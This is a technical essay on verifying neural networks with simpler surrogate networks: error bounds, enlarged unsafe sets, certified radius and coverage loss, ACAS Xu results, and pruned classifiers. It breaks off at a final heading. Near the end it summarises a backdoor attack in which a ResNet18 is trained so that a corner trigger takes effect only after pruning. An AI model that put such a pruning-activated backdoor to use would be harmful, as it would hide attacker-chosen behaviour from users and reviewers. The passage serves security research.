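The unsafe set U is a polyhedron, so shifting its inequalities separately could give a set larger than U⁺. Each inequality has coefficients 1 and −1, so an error bound of ε per score shifts it by 2ε, which gives y₁ ≤ yⱼ + 2ε for j = 2, …, 5. If an output satisfies all four shifted inequalities, lowering y₁ by ε and raising the other four scores by ε makes y₁ the lowest score or ties it for lowest. This single admissible error brings the output into U, so the output is in U⁺ and the shifts are exact.

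The same argument works whenever no output has a positive coefficient in one inequality and a negative coefficient in another. In the wedge, y₂ has both signs, so an error in y₂ that helps satisfy one inequality works against the other. With a Euclidean bound, the argument fails even for the aircraft property. Lowering y₁ by p and raising the other four scores by q each is an error of Euclidean size √(p² + 4q²). When those four scores are tied, an error of size ε can therefore close a gap of at most 1.118ε, while shifting each inequality separately allows for 1.414ε.

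The surrogate must therefore score some other advice more than 2ε below "clear of conflict" at every input in the region. Expanding the unsafe region by ε means loosening each inequality by 2ε, and loosening by only ε is not enough. Let ε = 0.1, and let g score "clear of conflict" at 0.15 and all other advice at 0. No inequality of the form y₁ ≤ yⱼ + 0.1 holds, so the output would pass. But f may score "clear of conflict" at 0.05 and the others at 0.1, and so give the forbidden advice.

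Other properties of these networks have the same structure. For example, the eighth allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" under certain conditions. Its unsafe set is the union of three regions, one for each of the other three scores being the lowest, and each region can be enlarged exactly. The first property limits the score of "clear of conflict" to a threshold, which *SpecRepair* gives as 1,500. For the surrogate, the threshold becomes 1,500 − ε, if ε is in the same units.

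### Origins in control theory

The idea of checking a simple model against an enlarged unsafe set is older than neural network verification. Engineers often model a physical system with differential equations in hundreds of variables, and finding everything such a system can do takes a lot of computation. According to Tran and colleagues, Han and Krogh (2004) replaced the equations with a smaller system and used a bound on the error to enclose the outputs of the original. They obtained part of that bound by simulating both systems from every corner of the set of starting states. A box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, so the method does not scale.

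Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, gave the idea a general theory. They had treated the special case of linear systems with bounded disturbances in a 2005 conference paper, *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every step of the other while an observer sees identical outputs. For physical quantities, identical outputs are too much to ask. Girard and Pappas therefore ask only for outputs that stay within a distance δ. An approximate bisimulation is a relation that pairs states of the two systems so that

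- the outputs of paired states differ by at most δ, and
- whatever step either system takes, the other has a step that leads to another pair.

By induction, the outputs then stay within δ of each other at every later time. If the reachable set of the simple system is more than δ away from the unsafe set, the original system is safe.

The bound δ comes from a bisimulation function, which assigns a number to each pair of states, one from each system. This number must be at least the distance between the two outputs, and the systems must be able to match each other's steps without increasing it. If each initial state is paired with the initial state of the other system that gives the smallest value, the largest value over these pairs is a valid δ for all time. For linear systems without disturbances, solving a standard matrix equation gives such a function.

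Girard and Pappas illustrate the method on a system with 100 variables. Computing its reachable set directly took 51 seconds on a Pentium 3. A model with six variables took less than a second, but its reachable set touched the enlarged unsafe set, so the result did not prove safety. A model with ten variables took about four seconds and proved safety. They conclude that a system which stays far from the unsafe set is easier to verify, because a cruder approximation is enough.

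Girard and Pappas also define a weaker measure, the reachability metric. It is, roughly, the smallest δ for which every reachable output of one system lies within δ of some reachable output of the other, whether or not the two outputs arise from corresponding behaviour. It can be far smaller than the output gap. In the running example with h = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the first scores of f and g differ by up to 0.163 at the same input, but both take every value from 0 to 1.928. The two reachable sets are therefore identical, and a property that concerns only the outputs would need no margin. However, computing this distance requires the reachable set of f, which the verification was meant to avoid computing. Girard and Pappas call the metric impossible to compute exactly for most infinite systems, and use step-by-step matching because it gives an upper bound that they can compute.

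### From dynamical systems to networks

Xiang and Shao applied approximate bisimulation to neural networks in 2022. Their version compares outputs only when they come from the same input. They computed ε with the merged network described earlier, expanded the unsafe region by ε, and verified the third ACAS Xu property on small compressed networks. This was enough to determine whether the property held for 18 of the 27 original networks.

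Their Definition 3 takes the largest distance between an output of one network and an output of the other, with the two outputs chosen independently. Under this definition, the distance between a network and an exact copy of itself is the diameter of its reachable set. For f and g in the running example, with h = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the distance would be 1.928 instead of 0.163. Enlarging the unsafe set by this distance is sound but nearly always useless.

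Definition 5 mistakenly sets the error to the supremum (the least upper bound) of all precisions ε at which the two networks are approximately bisimilar. Networks that match to within 0.1 also match to within 0.2, or 1,000, so the supremum is infinite. The definition should take the smallest such precision, as Girard and Pappas do. Equation 11 of the paper gives the intended quantity, the largest value of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over the inputs, which the merged network also computes. A smaller slip is that the text on the expansion refers to the unsafe region "in Definition 3", although Definition 2 introduces it.

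The paper does not specify the norm or write out the enlarged inequalities. Anyone reproducing the results should therefore shift each inequality of the aircraft property by 2ε, which is safe for both a per-score bound and a Euclidean one.

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, builds a smaller network by merging neurons in the same layer that have the same activation function, nearly the same biases, and nearly the same total weight from each group of neurons in the previous layer. The smaller network computes the same function if the match is exact, and Prabhakar bounds the difference in the outputs if it is approximate. The method covers tanh, but the merged network still uses tanh, so an exact verifier also needs a piecewise-linear surrogate of it. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two replacements, so the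 unsafe set has to be enlarged by that sum.

### A network inside a control loop

So far, the property has concerned the output of a single run of the network. A controller runs repeatedly, reading the state of a machine, issuing a command, and reading the new state a moment later. The unsafe set now contains states of the machine, such as two cars being too close together, so it can't be enlarged by the difference between the surrogate's command and the original network's. An error in one command also changes the state that the controller reads next.

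Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, handle this by enlarging the set of possible commands at every step. Their algorithm starts from the set of possible initial states and computes all the commands that the surrogate could issue there. It enlarges this set of commands by the gap and passes it to a tool for differential equations, which finds the states that the machine can reach before the next reading. The next round starts from these states. The enlargements compound, since a wider set of commands leads to a wider set of states, from which the surrogate can issue a still wider set of commands.

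How fast the error grows depends on the machine and the controller together. Suppose that one step takes a state s to F(s) = As + B·f(s), where A and B are fixed numbers, and let L be the steepest slope of F. If eₖ is the difference between the true state and the state of the surrogate loop after k steps, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + |B|ε.

The first term carries the old error forward, and the second adds the new gap. If both loops start in the same state, this gives eₖ ≤ |B|ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). The sum stays below 1/(1 − L) when L is less than 1, equals k when L is 1, and grows exponentially when L is greater than 1.

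Suppose a controller with output −2·tanh s pushes the state towards zero, so that the next state is s − 0.2·tanh s. For states between −1 and 1, the slope of this map is at most 0.917, so the error never exceeds 1.21ε, however long the loop runs. Enlarging the unsafe set once, by 1.21ε, therefore covers all steps, much as a single δ does for Girard and Pappas. If the controller has the wrong sign and pushes the state away from zero, the slope can reach 1.2, and the bound after 20 steps is 18.7ε.

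A step-by-step computation may lose more than this. The algorithm passes the sets of states and commands to the next stage separately, so that stage has to allow for every combination of state and command. In the example, states between 0.5 and 1 move to states between 0.408 and 0.848. When states and commands combine freely, the computed range is 0.348 to 0.908, which is wider than the starting range, although the true range has narrowed. With h = 0.5, the enlargement for the gap adds less than 0.01 to the width, while treating states and commands separately adds 0.12. The surrogate is then a minor source of error, and a finer one would hardly help.

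Xiang and Shao tested their algorithm on a cruise controller that must keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. The original network has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the surrogate has two layers of five. With 300 readings over three seconds and a gap of 1.0234 between the two networks' commanded accelerations, using the surrogate cut the computation time from 12.355 to 1.099 seconds.

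However, the algorithm enlarges the commands by only half the gap, and so does the proposition that justifies it. This is too little, because if f always exceeds g by exactly the gap, its largest output exceeds that of g by the full gap. The correct enlargement here is 1.0234, not 0.5117. In a rough calculation that ignores friction and the controller's own reaction, a constant command error equal to the missing 0.5117 changes the car's position by about 1.7 and its speed by about 1.3 over three seconds. The required distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the speed, so it rises by about 1.8. At the start, the cars are at least 83 apart and the required distance is at most 52.3. The correction therefore probably leaves the verdict unchanged, but the published sets are not proven to contain everything the original controller can do.

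The loop also makes it harder to ensure that ε applies. Xiang and Shao compute the gap once, in advance, for a fixed set of inputs, and the loop may produce inputs outside that set. The remedy is to check at each step that all the inputs the surrogate can receive, computed with the full enlargement, still lie in the region where the bound holds. This is not circular, because the inputs at one step depend only on earlier steps, which have already passed the check. If the check fails, the proof stops there until a bound for a larger region is available.

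The same concern arises when engineers build a model from separate parts. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that models that enclose the behaviour of each part still enclose the behaviour of the whole after the parts are connected in a feedback loop. However, these enclosures come from measurements and carry a statistical guarantee.

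## How much certified radius is lost

Researchers describe how robust a classifier is at a given input by its certified radius, the largest perturbation radius at which they have a robustness proof. The tightened requirement is a margin above 2ε instead of above zero, so proofs on g stop succeeding at a smaller radius. The size of this reduction depends on ε and on how quickly the margin shrinks as the radius grows.

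Let m(r) denote the worst-case margin of g over the ball of radius r around the input. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so m(r) never rises as r grows. The surrogate's radius at threshold t, written R(t), is the radius up to which m(r) stays above t. If the margin at the input is t or less, R(t) is zero, and if m(r) never falls to t, R(t) is infinite. Otherwise, m(R(t)) = t. The surrogate's own radius is R(0). The true radius of f, written ρ, is the radius up to which the worst-case margin of f stays above zero.

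### A bracket around the true radius

Suppose the error bound ε holds on every ball in question. At any radius r below R(2ε), the worst-case margin of g is above 2ε, so f is robust at r. Therefore ρ is at least R(2ε).

For the other side, consider the ball of radius R(−2ε). It contains an input at which the margin of g is −2ε. At that same input the margin of f is at most 2ε higher, so it is zero or negative, and f is not robust at this radius. Together,

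R(2ε) ≤ ρ ≤ R(−2ε).

This is the theorem of Li and colleagues on the worst-case margin, applied at each radius. The left end is the certified radius, and no method can certify f beyond the right end. The surrogate's own radius R(0) lies between the two ends, but f may fail at a smaller radius, so R(0) is not a certified radius for f.

The upper limit in the bracket is guaranteed only if the error bound ε holds on the larger ball, of radius R(−2ε). If ε is proved only on the smaller ball, the certificate is still valid, but the upper limit is not guaranteed.

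In the running example, f(x) = (2 tanh x, 0.6) at the input x = 1, the margins of both networks shrink as x decreases. The margin of f reaches zero where tanh x = 0.3, which is at x = ½·ln(1.3/0.7) = 0.310, so the true radius is 0.690. For h = 0.5, the first score of g is 1.848x between 0 and 0.5. The margin of g equals t at x = (0.6 + t)/1.848, so R(t) = 1 − (0.6 + t)/1.848. For h = 1, the slope 1.523 replaces 1.848. The pairwise bound requires a margin of t = ε in this example.

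| Spacing h | Surrogate's own radius | Certified, pairwise bound | Certified, 2ε rule | Upper limit R(−2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.727 |
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.480 | 0.353 | 0.859 |

These figures are rounded to the nearest thousandth, so a certificate would state 0.479 instead of 0.480.

With the finer spacing, the 2ε rule loses 0.067 of the true radius, or about 10%. Of this, 0.015 is the difference between the two networks' radii, and the tightening accounts for the remaining 0.052. With the coarser spacing, the loss is 0.337, almost half of the true radius, and the tightening accounts for most of it. Halving h cuts the loss by a factor of five and ε by a factor of four. The loss falls slightly faster because the finer surrogate also has a steeper margin where it crosses the threshold.

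### The least that the margin can cost

Suppose the margins of g at any two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. The worst-case margin then falls at a rate of at most L as the radius grows. If the worst input in a ball of radius r′ is moved towards the centre until it lies in a smaller ball of radius r, it moves at most r′ − r, so its margin rises by at most L·(r′ − r). Therefore m(r) is at most m(r′) + L·(r′ − r).

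Between R(2ε) and R(0), the worst-case margin falls from 2ε to zero. Hence

R(0) − R(2ε) ≥ 2ε/L.

This assumes that the margin at the input exceeds 2ε, since otherwise no radius is left to certify. In the running example the loss equals the limit, because the margin falls at the steepest slope of g all the way from one threshold to the other. For h = 0.5, the loss is 2ε/L = 0.096/1.848 ≈ 0.052.

The loss here is measured against the surrogate's own radius. Measured against the true radius of f, the loss may be zero. This happens for the network constructed earlier to show that no smaller margin is safe, because its true radius is exactly R(2ε).

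Overestimating L keeps this inequality valid but weakens it. Doubling L halves the lower bound on the loss. An upper bound requires a minimum rate of decrease. If m(r) falls at a rate of at least s between the two thresholds, the loss is at most 2ε/s.

### Why there is no general upper limit

Many networks have no such s. Suppose the margin of g starts at 1, falls by one unit per unit of distance until it reaches ε, stays at ε over a distance W, and then falls again at the old rate. Three ReLUs can compute this function of one input. The margin reaches 2ε at distance 1 − 2ε and zero at distance 1 + W, so the loss is W + 2ε. The inequality above guarantees only 2ε, and W can be as large as we like. If ε = 0.05 and W = 10, the certified radius is 0.9 and the surrogate's radius is 11. A smooth network that follows g closely enough also has a true radius close to 11.

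Saturation produces flat margins in ordinary tanh networks. For example, the network f(x) = (2.05, 2 tanh x) has an infinite true radius at the input x = 0, because 2 tanh x never reaches 2 and the first class always wins. The margin of f falls steeply at first and then levels off just above 0.05. With h = 0.5, the 2ε rule again requires a margin of 0.096, and the margin of g drops below that at x = 2.28, so the certified radius is 2.28. The pairwise bound requires only 0.048, which is just below the flat part of the curve, so it certifies every radius.

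This loss occurs although ε is almost tight. The largest actual gap between f and g lies between x = 0.5 and x = 1, where tanh is strongly curved. In the flat part, where the proof fails, f and g nearly coincide. Because a single ε applies to the whole ball, the margin in the flat part also has to cover the larger error that g makes elsewhere.

For a flat margin, one can check the loss by searching for R(2ε) and R(0) separately. If the two are far apart, a slightly smaller ε may gain a lot of radius. If they are close, most of the room for improvement is elsewhere, for instance in the gap between R(0) and the true radius.

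### Lipschitz certificates

The loss has an exact formula for a family of certificates based on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a robustness certificate from this bound. If M is the classification margin at the input and the whole score vector has Lipschitz constant L₀ in the Euclidean norm, no perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L₀) changes the class.

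The √2 arises for the same reason as the factor in a Euclidean output-gap bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for general norms, whose factors also match those for output gaps. If L bounds how fast the lead itself can change, the factor disappears and the certified radius is M/L.

When the certificate comes from g and has to hold for f, the margin drops to M − 2ε and the radius to (M − 2ε)/L. For every input with M above 2ε, the loss is 2ε/L, or 2ε/M as a share of the original radius. For h = 0.5 in the running example, M is 0.923 and the certified radius falls from 0.499 to 0.447, a loss of 10%. The absolute loss of 0.052 is the same for the exact verifier, whose certified radius is much larger at 0.623.

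The flat margins of the previous examples cause no further loss of radius here, because the certificate is computed as if the margin fell at the steepest possible rate from the input onwards, and so it never includes the radius that a plateau would add. This is why the formula is exact. A Lipschitz certificate for f also needs no surrogate. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so 2 tanh x has L = 2, and the direct certificate of 0.923/2 = 0.461 is larger than the one obtained through g.

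Some uncertainty about the loss returns when each competing class has its own constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues also state a condition of this kind, in which the constant depends on the difference between the last-layer weight vectors of the two classes. Suppose class A trails by 1 with constant 1, and class B trails by 0.2 with constant 0.1. Their radii are 1 and 2, so class A limits the certificate. With 2ε = 0.15 the radii become 0.85 and 0.5, so class B now sets the limit, and the certified radius falls by 0.5 instead of the 0.15 that the formula gives for class A. Here too, leads that change slowly are the most sensitive to the margin.

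These certificates can be very pessimistic. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the loss for a convolutional image classifier trained without any robustness measure. Their computed constant was about 39.9 times the network's real global constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one for each input would gain a further factor of 1.13, but the certificate would still be smaller than the distance to the nearest misclassified input that an attack found, by a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors put the certificate at about 1/80 of that distance. The split between the last two factors is uncertain because both depend on the largest gradients the search happened to find.

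Brau and colleagues discuss two-class networks whose single score, the difference between the two class scores, has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the decision boundary. Near the boundary, this score equals the distance to it. If g has this property and the relevant part of the ball lies within that neighbourhood, the exact formula describes the true radius. The margin then falls at rate 1, the loss is 2ε, and no plateau is possible. Most networks lack this property. Where the gradient is shorter than 1, the score changes more slowly than the distance, and the certificate understates the radius.

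### When ε depends on the radius

The bracket above treats ε as a constant. In practice, a larger ball lets each neuron take a wider range of values, so ε usually grows with the radius. The surrogate may change too, if we place its breakpoints to fit the ranges that the ball allows. We therefore look for the largest r at which

m(r) > 2ε(r),

where m(r) comes from the surrogate used for that ball. The usual method is binary search. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, describe it as the approach of most leading verifiers, and Brau and colleagues note that any complete verifier can produce a certificate this way. For a surrogate, each step has three parts: choose a radius, prove a bound ε for that ball, then run the verifier on g with the matching threshold. If the proof succeeds, the next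 radius is larger, otherwise smaller.

The following table shows the search for the running example with a surrogate made of two segments that meet at the centre of the ball and end at its edges. Each segment has length r, so the interpolation formula gives ε = 0.192r². The breakpoint at the left edge lies on the curve of f, so the worst-case margin of g is 2 tanh(1 − r) − 0.6. The search starts between r = 0 and r = 1.

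| Radius tried | Required margin 2ε | Worst-case margin of g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.324 | proved |
| 0.75 | 0.217 | −0.110 | not proved |
| 0.625 | 0.150 | 0.117 | not proved |
| 0.5625 | 0.122 | 0.223 | proved |
| 0.59375 | 0.136 | 0.171 | proved |

The search converges to a certified radius just under 0.610. The fixed grid with h = 1 also covers the ball with two segments, but its certified radius is only 0.353 because its segments do not shrink with the ball.

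Reusing a single ε, computed for the largest radius of interest, saves work but reduces the certified radius. If we fit the two segments to radius 0.75 and keep both g and 2ε = 0.217 for all smaller radii, the certified radius is 0.513 instead of 0.610.

Each successful step is a proof for its radius and all smaller ones, so a verifier timeout does not make the result unsound, but it can make the search settle on a radius that is too small. Ten steps narrow the starting interval by a factor of about a thousand, and each step may need a full run of an exact verifier.

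The growth of ε with r matters less for other sources of error. In Murray's certificates for floating-point execution, the error bound scales with the size of the numbers in the network, starting from the Euclidean length of the input plus the radius. For the CIFAR-10 image classifier, that sum averages 29.2, of which the radius contributes 0.141, about half a percent. A single bound for all radii up to 0.141 would therefore lose almost nothing. By contrast, interpolation error with a fixed number of pieces grows roughly with the square of each neuron's range.

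### Radii reported for smooth networks

Zhang and colleagues compared three verifiers on 20 networks with S-shaped activations such as sigmoid and tanh, measuring perturbations by the largest change to any input value. Each network's best average certified radius ranged from 0.0038, for a dense CIFAR-10 network, to 0.0882, for a convolutional MNIST network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0038 is about one step of an 8-bit pixel. The small dense MNIST networks had averages between 0.006 and 0.010.

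These are the radii the verifiers proved, so the true radii may be larger. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, enlarged the certified radii of sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks by 10.64% on average, and by up to 66.53%, solely by enclosing the activation functions more tightly. A surrogate that reduces the radius by 10%, as in the running example with h = 0.5, would cancel a typical improvement of this kind.

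The fraction of the radius lost depends on the size of 2ε relative to the margin at the input, as with Lipschitz certificates. A small radius does not by itself mean that ε must be small, because ε is measured in scores and the radius in pixel values. Suppose an input has a margin of 5 and a radius of 0.0077, and the margin falls steadily. Its slope is then about 650, so an ε of 0.1 reduces the radius by 0.2/650, or 0.0003, which is 4%.

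More recent papers on smooth activations tend to report the number of inputs verified at a fixed radius instead. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also counts verified instances. These counts don't show how far each verified input's certified radius exceeds the chosen value.

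Li and colleagues varied the radius from 0.02 to 0.18 for an MNIST classifier with two hidden sigmoid layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Out of 100 test images, the number at which the network is truly robust fell from 94 to 1. So 93 of the images have a true radius within that range, and for those near the lower end, a loss of 0.01 would be a large share of the radius.

The loss is easiest to read from a curve of the certified margin against the radius. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) plots such curves for Euclidean perturbations and compares methods by where their curves cross zero. The radius left after the deduction would be where the same curve crosses 2ε. However, the plotted curves average the bounds over 20 inputs and nine competing classes. The crossing point of an average is not the average of the crossing points, so measuring the loss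 would require the curve for each input.

No published study appears to have directly measured how much certified radius is lost to a margin that covers a surrogate's error. Murray's floating-point experiments come closest. In his check, the margin at the input must exceed the sum of L times the radius and a deduction for rounding error. He reports the average deduction divided by the average of L times the radius. Dividing a deduction by L converts it into radius, so this ratio is roughly the radius lost as a share of the radius being certified.

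The ratio was 0.08 for a classifier of handwritten characters with 62 classes. At the radius of 0.3 used for that classifier, the loss is about 0.024 in the Euclidean norm. The ratio was 0.17 for one of the networks on particle-physics data. For CIFAR-10 it was 1.09, so the deduction reduces the radius by about 0.15, more than the 0.141 that Murray set out to certify. On average, a CIFAR-10 image needs about twice the margin it would need for the same check in exact arithmetic.

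## How many properties drop out of the proof

Most evaluations fix the input regions in advance and count the successful proofs, rather than searching for the certified radius of every input. Verified coverage is the share of cases for which a proof succeeds. A case can be a test input with the ball around it, one cell of a larger input region, or one property of one network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper that contains the transfer theorem, defines certified accuracy as the share of labelled inputs whose worst-case margin is above zero. An exact verifier with enough time reaches this figure, and no sound verifier can exceed it.

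### Which cases the margin removes

Let mᵢ be the worst-case margin of g in case i and εᵢ the output-gap bound for that case, and assume that the verifier finishes every run. On g alone, it proves the property wherever mᵢ is above zero. To prove it for f, it needs mᵢ above 2εᵢ. The cases that drop out are exactly those with

0 < mᵢ ≤ 2εᵢ,

and the loss of coverage is their share of all cases. If a single ε serves every case and F(t) is the share of cases with a margin of at most t, the loss is F(2ε) − F(0). For small ε, this is about 2ε times the density of margins just above zero. In a reachability query, the distance between the reachable set of g and the unsafe set replaces the margin, and the query drops out if that distance is above zero but at most ε.

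This formula measures the loss relative to g, but the original network f may have the property in more or fewer cases than g. By the transfer theorem, f can have it only where mᵢ is above −2εᵢ. A verifier that could decide f directly would therefore prove every case that the tightened requirement on g proves, plus at most those with margins between −2εᵢ and 2εᵢ.

ε alone is a poor indicator of coverage, because it depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply the last layer's weights and constants by ten in both networks, every margin and every ε grows tenfold, but the predicted classes and the coverage stay the same. Coverage depends on how many margins are small compared with 2ε.

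In an invented example, surrogates A and B each have the property in 70 of 100 cases, but most of A's margins are large and most of B's are small.

| Worst-case margin of g | Cases for A | Cases for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 30 | 30 |
| above 0, up to 0.1 | 4 | 28 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.2 | 6 | 20 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 15 | 12 |
| above 0.4 | 45 | 10 |

With an error bound of ε = 0.05, the verifier proves 66 cases for A but only 42 for B. With ε = 0.1, it proves 60 and 22. With ε = 0.2, A loses 25 cases, fewer than the 28 that B loses with ε = 0.05. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 recovers 20 cases for B and only 6 for A, so the extra solver time for a finer surrogate is much more useful for B.

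### From lost radius to lost coverage

The margins also depend on the chosen radius. If the deduction shortens every certified radius by the same amount Δ, coverage at radius r falls to the coverage g alone would have at r + Δ. A table of g's coverage at different radii therefore shows how much coverage is lost for a given Δ.

Li and colleagues provide such a table for a ReLU network with 24 hidden neurons that separates genuine from forged banknotes. An exact method decided all 100 test inputs at each of six radii. The last column is calculated from the counts in the second, supposing that this network were a surrogate and that the deduction took 0.02 off every radius.

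| Radius | Robust inputs out of 100 | Inputs lost if every radius shrinks by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 78 | 23 |
| 0.06 | 55 | 24 |
| 0.08 | 31 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.12 | 2 | not known |

The same loss of radius removes between 12 and 24 inputs, depending on the radius being proved. The count is highest at intermediate radii, where the true radii are most crowded, but the fraction of proofs lost keeps growing, from a sixth at a radius of 0.02 to six in seven at 0.10.

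### The aircraft networks

The best-documented loss of coverage comes from Xiang and Shao's test of the ACAS Xu property that forbids "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Each of the 27 original networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and its surrogate has two layers of 10. Xiang and Shao also verified all the originals directly, so the correct answer is known in every case.

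The surrogates proved the property for 18 networks and left 9 undecided. Of the 9 undecided cases, the original network was safe in 6 and unsafe in 3. These totals come from adding up the rows of the paper's table by outcome.

| Outcome on the surrogate | Networks | Range of ε | Time on the originals (s) | Time on the surrogates (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446.0 | 7.2 |
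| Undecided, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783.2 | 4.2 |
| Undecided, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| All | 27 | 0.0013 to 0.1838 | 2,238.3 | 13.1 |

Using surrogates reduced the number of verified networks from 24 of 27 (89%) to 18 (67%). Three of the 27 networks are unsafe, so no sound method could prove them safe. Verification with surrogates therefore missed a quarter of the 24 safe networks.

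For the safe networks, ε alone separates the successes from the failures. Every proved network has an ε of at most 0.0254, and every lost one has an ε of at least 0.0369. This does not establish a general threshold near 0.03, because the evidence is 24 networks from one family, all with the same property and similar score scales. Xiang and Shao attribute the failures mainly to ε being too large, but they do not report the surrogates' margins.

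Without knowing the margins, there are two possible explanations for each of the six lost networks. The surrogate may have satisfied the property, but by too small a margin, which is the loss that the formula describes. Or the surrogate may have given the forbidden advice for some input because 20 neurons approximated the original poorly, in which case the proof would have failed even without the deduction. Verifying the six surrogates again with the original unsafe set would settle the question, and the first runs took only about four seconds in total.

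### What happens to the saving in time

Xiang and Shao conclude that the surrogates "significantly reduced" the total verification time, even though the undecided cases have to go back to the original networks. Individual networks can be verified much faster as surrogates. The first network took 463 seconds in its original form and 0.19 seconds as a surrogate, but the surrogate left the property undecided, so the 463-second run is still needed.

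The whole method takes about 1,805 seconds, with 13.1 seconds for all the surrogates and 1,792.3 seconds for the nine originals. Verifying all the originals directly takes 2,238 seconds, so the method saves 433 seconds, or 19%, before counting the time needed to determine ε.

The saving is this small because the surrogates failed on the networks that were slowest to verify. They proved 75% of the safe networks, but the six they lost include the five slowest originals and account for 80% of the total time. The number of proofs can therefore be a misleading guide to the time saved. If the surrogates had proved those six as well, the total would have been about 22 seconds.

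The paper gives no time for computing ε. The method saves time only if this step averages less than 16 seconds per network, and 13 of the 27 original networks took less than that to verify directly. The computation runs on a merged network that contains the original's 300 neurons and the surrogate's 20, so an exact reachability computation on it should take at least about as long as one on the original alone. If Xiang and Shao computed ε this way, the whole method took more than 4,000 seconds, nearly twice as long as direct verification. They describe ε as an over-approximation of the true difference, which suggests they used a faster method, but that would raise a different problem.

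Just before its last layer, the merged network holds f(x) and g(x) side by side. A tool that computes these values exactly has also computed the reachable set of f, which we can compare directly with the unsafe set. If the tool instead encloses the neurons of each network separately, then for every input x the enclosure combines the true g(x) with every value y that it allows for f(x). Since ε bounds the difference for all of these combinations, y is within ε of g(x). If the surrogate passes the tightened check, g(x) is outside the enlarged unsafe set, so y is outside the original one. The enclosure of f therefore already proves the property without the surrogate.

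This argument applies only when the bound on the gap comes from enclosing the two networks separately. A surrogate can make more properties provable when the bound uses the similarity between the two networks, as the layer-by-layer bound for interpolated activations does. That bound starts from the small error of each activation and does not need to enclose f on its own.

### A pruned image classifier

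Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero. Li and colleagues did not test their transfer theorem on pruned networks, but Evans and Tanner (2026) tested a related bound in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*.

They studied a type of attack in which a network behaves normally until someone compresses it. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images so that a white square in the corner of an image would make the network predict a class the attacker chose, but only after pruning. The guarantee here concerns the pruned network, so f is the pruned network and g is the full one.

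Let θ be the list of all weights and Δθ the change that pruning makes to it. If L bounds how fast the scores change with the weights at a given input, the two score vectors differ by at most L·‖Δθ‖ in the Euclidean norm. Pruning can therefore change the class only if

margin of the full network ≤ √2·L·‖Δθ‖.

This is the rule for a Euclidean output-gap bound, applied to a single input instead of a ball. Evans and Tanner tested it on one image, on which the full network had a margin of 2.55.

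| Sparsity | Margin after pruning | Margin that the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 1.61 | class guaranteed |
| 11% | 2.55 | 5.40 | no guarantee, class unchanged |
| 12% | 2.55 | 10.76 | no guarantee, class unchanged |
| 16% | 1.23 | 57.77 | no guarantee, class unchanged |
| 17% | −2.83 | 72.87 | class changed |

The paper gives the limit of the guarantee as 11% in one place and below 11% in another, but its numbers support 10%. Its table also lists ‖Δθ‖ as 0.0168 at 11% sparsity, which is larger than the 0.0135 at 12% and inconsistent with the required margin of 5.40. This is probably a misprint for 0.0068, which would fit both.

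The rule is more pessimistic than the gap between 10% and 17% suggests. With L at about 564, a margin of 2.55 allows the weights to move by about 0.0032. The class actually changed when they had moved by somewhere between 0.0726 and 0.0914, 23 to 29 times as much. At 16% sparsity the margin had dropped by 1.32, while the rule allowed for a drop of 57.77. An input with a similar L would therefore need a margin more than twenty times as large to keep its guarantee at 16%.

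The guarantee at 10% is also weaker than a proof. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the derivative of the scores with respect to the weights, using an iterative method that approaches the largest value from below, so the estimate can be too low. Even an exact derivative at one setting of the weights would not limit how fast the scores change between those weights and the pruned ones. A proof would need an upper bound on L over that whole path. That bound could be larger than the estimate, and the proof would then certify even less.

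One image is not enough to determine how many inputs lose their guarantee. The only figure covering many inputs is the attack's success rate, which exceeded 70% on triggered images at about 20% sparsity. Measuring the share of inputs that remain verified would require the full network's margin and a proved L for every test image.

Agreement on test data cannot replace a bound, because two networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary images can behave very differently on others. In a related experiment in the paper, Evans and Tanner took another ResNet18 and replaced the last layer's weight matrix, which had rank 10, with its closest rank-8 approximation. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%, but the share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class rose from 10.0% to 98.4%.

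### What is known for smooth networks

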